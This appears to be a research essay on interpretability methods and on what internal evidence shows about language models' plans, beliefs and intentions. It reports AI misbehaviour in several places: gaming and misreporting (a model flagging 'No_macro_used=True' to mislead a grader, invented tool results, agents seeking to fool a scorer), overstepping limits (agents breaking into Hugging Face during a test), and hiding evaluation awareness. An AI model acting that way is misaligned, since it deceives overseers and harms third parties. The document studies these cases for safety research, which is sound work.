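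Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the next token:

1. They substitute features for the model's neurons, correct for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and keep the original model's pattern of attention.
2. They calculate the effect of each feature on later ones by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2.
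3. They discard whatever has little effect on the output, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes.
4. They look at texts in which each remaining feature is active, give it a label, and group features with similar meanings.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

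The graph describes the substitute model, not Claude itself. In tests on a smaller model, an uncorrected substitute predicted the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. The corrections make the two match exactly on the prompt under study, but the substitute might still produce its output through different steps.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed Claude's "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features instead, it named other state capitals. These interventions provide evidence that the model uses these features, which a probe can't provide by itself.

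Some interventions work only when researchers push features well beyond their normal strength (six times the normal activity in one experiment), so they may show what a model can do under unusual conditions. The substitute model also uses the original model's attention patterns as given, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. The researchers got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those.

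### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although Claude writes one token at a time, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point led the model towards "habit" and also changed the words in between. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. A poem about the silver moon, for instance, continued "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some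 or because the model doesn't always plan.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment because Claude's internals aren't public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in each sound and subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activation of one token near the end of the first line. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

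Adding this difference might only change the model's record of how the first line sounded, and the model might still look for a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the second. In a further experiment that addresses this, the researchers took second lines the models had written without interference and removed the last word. Each model then completed its own lines without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line were already making that rhyme more likely.

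Here the model has something that functions as a plan, although no text mentions it. The next section describes how researchers changed a planned rhyme by editing a written description of an activation.

### An account of addition that doesn't match the addition

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59, it answered 95. According to the graph, the model ran two calculations at once. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

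The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. The output described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same estimating and last-digit features, and nothing that looked like carrying.

By convention, the reply reports how the speaker did the sum. If the graph is right, that report is false, but it is still an excellent justification, since anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is correct. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might well have used those steps to reach the answer.

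Graphs can also distinguish between written calculations that look similar. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model worked it out from the square root of 64. It couldn't work out the cosine of 23,423 but wrote that it had used a calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. In another version, the final step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt said that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the person's answer, the model's working changed to match, which didn't happen with the square root.

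### How often text and internals agree

These cases came from careful study of single prompts. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches across whole sets of questions, using three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For each response, they recorded whether the chain of thought described a certain method and whether a probe indicated that the model was using it. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement.

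One task used questions like "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" A model can first identify the spouse, Justin Bieber, or go straight to the answer. Depending on the model, 32% to 54% of responses named an intermediate person or thing that the probe did not detect. Hong and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model went straight to the answer, even though its response included the intermediate step.

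I think this interpretation is premature. A model must compute "Justin Bieber" somewhere before writing it, and the probe was applied only at the end of "Hailey Bieber", once in the question and once in the first step of the reasoning. The model may have computed the name shortly afterward, and could then have used it by attending to its own text.

The evidence on multiplication is better because the researchers trained the probe to recognise cases in which altering the working changed the answer. Each model had to write out two partial products and add them. In 24% of Qwen3-8B's responses, the written sum was consistent, but the probe indicated that the model had recalled the answer instead of using the partial products.

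Hong and colleagues then trained the models to increase agreement between the text and the probe, in some cases by rewarding agreement along with correct answers. The scores generally rose, but for different reasons. On multiplication, the models began to use their written working. Among the problems that had improved, altering a partial product changed the output 72% of the time, up from 29%. On the questions about relatives and in a hint test, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training, so the models had changed what they reported but not how they reached the answer.

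This training is relevant to selected function because a reward for agreement, unlike a reward for right answers alone, directly selects for accurate descriptions of how the model worked. It does so only to the extent that the probe is right, which it was in 83% to 91% of test cases. There is a risk that a model will learn activations that produce the rewarded probe reading without changing how it works. The intervention on multiplication makes this unlikely for that task, and the improvements also appeared when the researchers examined the models with other tools.

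Agreement is still a poor guide to causal role. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the features active when a model answers immediately with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. Removing the features common to both lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing an equal number of randomly chosen features. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of this effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above the median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

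### What would count as a belief

Boppana and colleagues describe the state their probe detects as the model's "belief". Deciding whether that is the right word requires some standard for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state:

- accuracy: it should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know;
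- coherence: it should fit together logically, so that a model confident that a refund has gone out isn't also confident that it hasn't;
- uniformity: it should work the same way across subjects, from refunds to French history;
- use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

None of these is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent without being beliefs, and they treat coherence and uniformity as matters of degree. They also acknowledge that some accounts of belief look to how the believer behaves and don't require internal representations.

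The R1 probe does fairly well on uniformity, since it was trained only on the recall set but also worked, less accurately, on science questions. Its accuracy is less clear, because the researchers trained it to predict R1's choices rather than the truth. They also didn't alter R1's internal state to see whether its answer changed, so they haven't shown that R1 uses what the probe detects. A safer claim is that the probe detects which answer R1 is likely to give.

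### Testing a probe for deception

A probe for deception would help anyone who has to rely on a model's statements. Researchers would train it on activations from deceptive and honest outputs, then check it against further examples. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack the examples needed for this check, because it is hard to label a model's outputs confidently as deceptive or honest.

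If a shop's bot writes "Your refund will arrive by Friday" and the refund doesn't arrive, someone who labels the message deceptive must first decide that the bot represented the date as false and was trying to make the customer believe it. The bot might instead have been repeating a phrase that customers like. A hospital can check a new blood test for cancer against biopsies, but there is no comparable way to check a bot's intentions. If the labels rest on guesses about intent, a probe that matches them has learned to reproduce those guesses.

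Researchers can create clearer cases by instructing a model to lie. But a probe trained on these cases may detect the instruction or role-playing, which need not involve deceiving anyone. A probe for whether a model represents a statement as false is easier to train, because researchers can label statements true or false without knowing what the model intended. Such a probe would help distinguish a lie from a mistake if the state it detects meets standards like Herrmann and Levinstein's, but it wouldn't show why the model produced the false statement.

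### Whether internal evidence could reveal an intention

The "rabbit" features seem to link representation to behaviour in the way that Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. They represent a word before the model writes it, influence the words that lead up to it, and stop doing so when researchers suppress them.

An intention to write a particular *word* doesn't settle what the word means. To do that, the link to the word would have to start from something more like a concept. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. If a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", researchers could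 similarly look for features for the animal or the sports equipment, and test whether those features caused the model to write "bat". Finding such a link would answer one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections, though they could still deny that it amounts to an intention.

A communicative intention requires more, because it must involve a reader. The closest case in this research is a model that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to write responses that would score well with reward models, the programs that rate a language model's responses during training. The training material included invented reports that reward models have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the task. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases that were active in every one of 100 short conversations. When they suppressed these features, the probability that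 the model would add such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

So a representation of what an evaluator likes can shape a text. This still differs from Grice's case of the driver who flashes her headlights. The verse was there to win a high score, which didn't require the evaluator to come to believe anything or to recognise the model's aim. During training, the model had been penalised for mentioning the tastes it was catering to.

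For the refund bot, researchers would need to find a state that represents what the customer believes about her money. If they altered that state to represent her as already knowing the date, and the bot no longer mentioned Friday, that would be evidence that the bot had produced the sentence in order to inform her. To meet Grice's further condition, they would also have to show that the bot represents her as believing the date partly because she recognises that it is trying to tell her.

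## Evidence from inside the model put into words: natural language autoencoders

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, and circuit tracing takes experts a lot of work for each prompt. Neither helps much when researchers have no idea why a model behaved as it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't require researchers to choose what to look for first. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic, where the method was developed, has used it to examine Claude models before releasing them.

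### From an activation to English and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation. Researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The reconstructor reads the description, without access to the activation, and produces a list of numbers that should match the original. Training has two stages:

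1. **Warm start.** At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads each text and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
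2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes new descriptions and the reconstructor turns them back into activations. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor learns to make closer matches at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from the style of the warm start.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

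‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

To judge whether an error is small, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

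FVE = 1 − (average error using descriptions) / (average error using the average activation)

If these errors were 0.08 and 0.4, the FVE would be 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

FVE measures only how good the reconstructions are. The calculation doesn't check descriptions against the facts, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description is true, and even a readable description can be false. The calculation also doesn't require that a person can read the text. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

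### Descriptions compared with other evidence

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

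The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. These faulty examples are good evidence because they exist regardless of what the NLA produces. They support the explanation of where the habit came from, but they don't confirm every claim in the descriptions, such as the claim that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker.

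In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a lie about the tool's result. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, since features for a number ending in 91 were active from the original problem onwards and outweighed features for the tool's 92. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone, though the graph doesn't test that conclusion.

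The reconstructor allows a different kind of check because it can turn an edited description into a change to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 completed the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had, and the descriptions at the line break mentioned that rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled version of the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When the change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

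The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of one token in the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty instead. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random change. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

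The most striking description has the least support. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had to complete a training task without using macros. It used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. In the descriptions, this line was a way to mislead the grader. If they were right, the line was there to affect a reader's judgement, which is close to the kind of aim that a communicative intention requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no separate test of this description. One test would be to edit the description to say that the grader already knows about the macro, and see whether the model still writes the line.

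### Evaluation awareness that a model does not state

Developers test models in invented situations. The results are less informative if a model behaves differently because it represents the situation as a test. Some models write that they suspect a test, but in the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail Kyle without mentioning that suspicion. One description of its activations nevertheless read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

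To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description of each token. A language model graded every description, and the researchers counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the grader's on 97%. This shows that the grader classified the wording much as they did, but not that the descriptions were correct.

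Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test. The researchers therefore changed three things that ought to affect it:

- **The source of the transcript.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai.
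- **The model's activations.** The researchers compared activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested with those from a matched prompt, and used the difference to push the model in either direction. The measured rate rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried.
- **The realism of the prompt.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

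The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. In transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The rates are useful for comparisons but mean little on their own. Suppose each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake. Reading 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and reading 500 would wrongly flag about 39%. The method also missed awareness in the blackmail scenario, where the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model wrote that it suspected one. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test.

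Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these manipulations change some internal state, but question whether that state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way, and a model could represent a prompt as an exam question without representing that it is itself being tested. This is hard to rule out for the chemistry question because the rewrite removed the lettered options as well as making the request more realistic.

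### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was processing. In one example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Errors like this are usually related to the text's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

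They therefore read descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and check claims about a text against the text itself. They try to confirm claims about the model with another method before relying on them. The evidence for the first two rules comes only from claims about the text, so it is uncertain how well they work for claims about what a model is planning. An error about the model's state could also recur across tokens.

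In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded the verbalizer for true claims, using a language model as the judge. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims but became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward referred to a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final stage made the checkable claims more accurate without making the descriptions much vaguer. The reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge had nothing to check them against.

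### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description explains anything. They imagine a description with two parts. The first links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says the activation represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, researchers could delete the second part, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score might hardly change.

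A witness can similarly describe a man's coat well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did. Šekrst and Geld would say the witness has *identified* the man but not correctly *characterised* his actions. Reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, but readers usually want to know what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could reply that they never treat a good reconstruction as proof, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. They use the NLA to form a hypothesis, then check it against training data, attribution graphs or the effects of an edit. This reply works well for the Russian answers but less well for hidden goals and unstated evaluation awareness, for which independent evidence is hardest to find and people most want a tool like this.

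They could also point to an experiment in which they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so truth appears to have some effect on the score. Šekrst and Geld answer that deleting a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both results would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, since true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what a state does.

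The edit from "reward" to "penalty" is a better reply because it changed how the numbers were described, and the model's behaviour changed as one would predict. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but think the edit may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show the effect of the numbers added to the model's internal state, not what the original state was doing. Researchers could test this by making the same edit when a user asks for an even number and the prompt doesn't mention rewards. If the model started giving odd numbers, the edit would be supplying new information, and the original experiment would be weaker evidence about what the model had represented.

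The two sides disagree less than the title of Šekrst and Geld's paper suggests. Šekrst and Geld recommend this same editing procedure as a test, along with separate fields for the parts of a description that identify a state and the parts that characterise it. The two sides disagree mostly about how much an untested description is worth.

### Whether the reconstructor can tell true from false

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of the objection on a publicly released NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment scored each description by how closely the reconstructor's output matched the activation. An activation's own description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than copies of itself containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage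 points), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In one conversation, the false copy changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". On average, such copies increased the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the two lists of numbers, by only 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore much more sensitive to changes in wording than to whether the claims were true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes reconstruction that depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

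The comparison covered only 35 conversations, and it treated the NLA's original description as the true one, although NLAs often make false claims. It also tested only claims about the conversation, which people can check without an NLA.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood studied a question closer to explanation. Two small models answered survey questions with and without pressure towards a particular option, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA's descriptions. In the scores below, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

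| What the classifier had to work out | Score on survey questions |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model gave | 0.98 or higher |
| Which option the pressure favoured, where measurable | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The descriptions mentioned the influence and the answer, but gave little indication of whether one had caused the other. Scores on causation were much higher on another dataset (0.83 to 0.92), but it had only 32 distinct claims, and Sood thinks it was probably an easier test. For one model under pressure from a supposed majority, a probe scored 0.86 and the descriptions scored 0.58, so in that case, at least, the activation contained relevant information that the verbalizer left out. Sood also added a sentence to the descriptions stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one,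 so training would probably have done little to reinforce such sentences.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers researchers' questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Developers train it on questions they already know the answers to, often because the original prompt told the model what to do. A researcher interested in evaluation awareness can ask the oracle about it, whereas an NLA's short description may leave it out.

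The question can also suggest an answer. If researchers ask whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle might answer yes because that sounds plausible. Nobody had asked about nationality in the case of the Russian replies, so the references to Russian were better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some verbalizers to work as oracles, and rewording a question could change these oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, its output was a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

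*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on behaviour that arose without special training. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents the original transcript and asked them to predict whether an edit like this would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a list of active features. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned the relevant cue and the behaviour, but they stated that the cue caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change it.

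Descriptions have been more useful for finding out *what* a model represents. In one audit, an AI agent investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, the agent discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its descriptions may have drawn partly on what it had already learned about those biases.

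### Information that can be put into words

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions contain information that a model can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. A much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did well from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models.

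*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests bears on whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented text included phrases like "mock license records". The judge found such signs in only about 1% of transcripts where the model had invented nothing. If the model represented the records as false, it was not mistaken about them. But the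 word "mock" is consistent both with lying and with treating the task as a demonstration in which made-up records were acceptable. The results also varied widely between training runs.

Some information may never appear in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it behave differently. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the model's activations. So a description that doesn't mention a dangerous plan is only weak evidence that there is no plan.

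### The description is another generated text

An NLA's description raises the same question as the text it is supposed to explain. By convention, "The model is planning to end the line with 'rabbit'" reports a plan, but training selected such sentences because they helped the reconstructor, after the verbalizer had learned to write like Claude's summaries. The description also did not help produce the couplet, because a separate model wrote the description afterwards. It can affect the model under study only if researchers convert it into numbers and add them to the model's activations.

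In one respect, an NLA is closer to human communication than a chain of thought is. The verbalizer produces text for a reader, the reconstructor, and the verbalizer's reward depends on what the reconstructor outputs. But the reconstructor only has to reproduce the activation, so it doesn't have to believe the description, and a claim that doesn't help with the reconstruction need not be true.

Human readers are likely to take the description differently, especially when the announcement's subtitle describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. They propose that auditors test a claim about what a state does before putting it on the record, and report how often the NLA is wrong about claims that people can check.

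Suppose an NLA describes the activation at "Wait, let me check that again" as doubt about a multiplication. Researchers could change "doubt" to "confidence" in the description, use the reconstructor to make the corresponding change in the model, and count how often the model still redoes the multiplication. They would also have to try the edit where the description mentions no doubt. If it reduced rechecking just as much there, the edit would probably be adding confidence, and its effect would not show that the model had been in doubt.

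## Reading the logs of agents at work

Resampling a sentence or editing an activation requires access to the model, but people who investigate a real incident often have only logs of the messages that AI agents sent, the commands they ran and sometimes their chains of thought. An agent is a language model that runs commands, receives the results and chooses its next step, often for hours or days. Investigators have to work out from the logs what the agents were doing, and usually why.

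In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a shared server where they could leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't rerun any of its decisions.

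### Counting and sampling the messages

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up for posting. The fragments made up about 6,000 files, and the board also held some 63,000 other messages. Wijk and colleagues put the total at over 70,000 messages and files, allowing for entries they couldn't classify. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

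Many messages opened with a label such as ASK or HOLD, so a program could sort them by their first few characters. For the week of the incident, it counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results and 3,810 attempts at coordination. These categories describe a message's conventional function only roughly, since greetings, thanks and apologies all count as sharing information. They also don't show how a message worked in practice. One agent announced a high-stakes plan and invited vetoes, but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. No other agent replied in time, and the first agent went ahead with the plan.

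To find out what led to the messages, the investigators needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI's first sets contained about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues tested the sets' coverage by taking 100 messages at random and looking for their writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the writers of only three of those, though OpenAI later found six. Most of the relevant activity was missing, and choosing transcripts for signs of a break-in could also make the agents look more single-minded than they were.

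OpenAI then searched for every agent that had touched the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that had produced 93, and an agent that had probably produced six more.

### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read them. The model made twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators checked selected passages but had to rely on the model for much of the rest, including over a thousand pages of analysis.

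Some of the misreadings were basic. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a joint project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

Other mistakes concerned purpose. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, but the model's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. A second analysis, also by a model, argued that the agent had approval from the board and might have supposed that the repository's owner approved too. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered the other 5% of the agents, and although the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, they couldn't rule them out.

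### Why METR's team thought the agents were after the scorer

Wijk and colleagues had the model examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and tag every reason it found in their transcripts, so an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
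| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also tagged each agent with one main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. These two motives are hard to separate, because a record of another attempt might also reveal how the scorer works. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely.

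Better evidence is that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers that the test asked for. They wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong route. Details about the scorer are much more useful to an agent in that position than an answer key. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read transcripts, so an investigator who knew only the real rules of the test would have had no reason to suspect this motive. It became apparent only from the agents' messages and chains of thought.

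The count of 97 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most messages on the board were already about ways to fool the scorer. If 95 out of 100 agents would have received the same tag the day before, when few of them were attacking Hugging Face, an interest in the scorer doesn't explain why they joined the attack. The tags also record reasons that agents wrote down, and a written reason may have almost no measurable effect on what a model does, as with the sentences about self-preservation in the blackmail experiments.

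### How OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. It classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Fooling a scorer is also reward hacking, so both reports describe the same general kind of behaviour, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find.

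One of OpenAI's own figures favours METR's reading. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had written that their task was impossible, and an agent that has concluded this has less reason to look for a solution. But they could have been looking for both, and it isn't possible to tell from either report how many would have joined for solutions alone.

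OpenAI also had evidence about what training had selected for, which METR's investigation did not cover. It found cases in training where a model earned a reward after breaking into parts of its environment. In one case, an agent copied a hidden reference answer. This kind of probing became more common over one training run. This history explains why agents would search beyond the limits of a task, whether for an answer or for information about a scorer.

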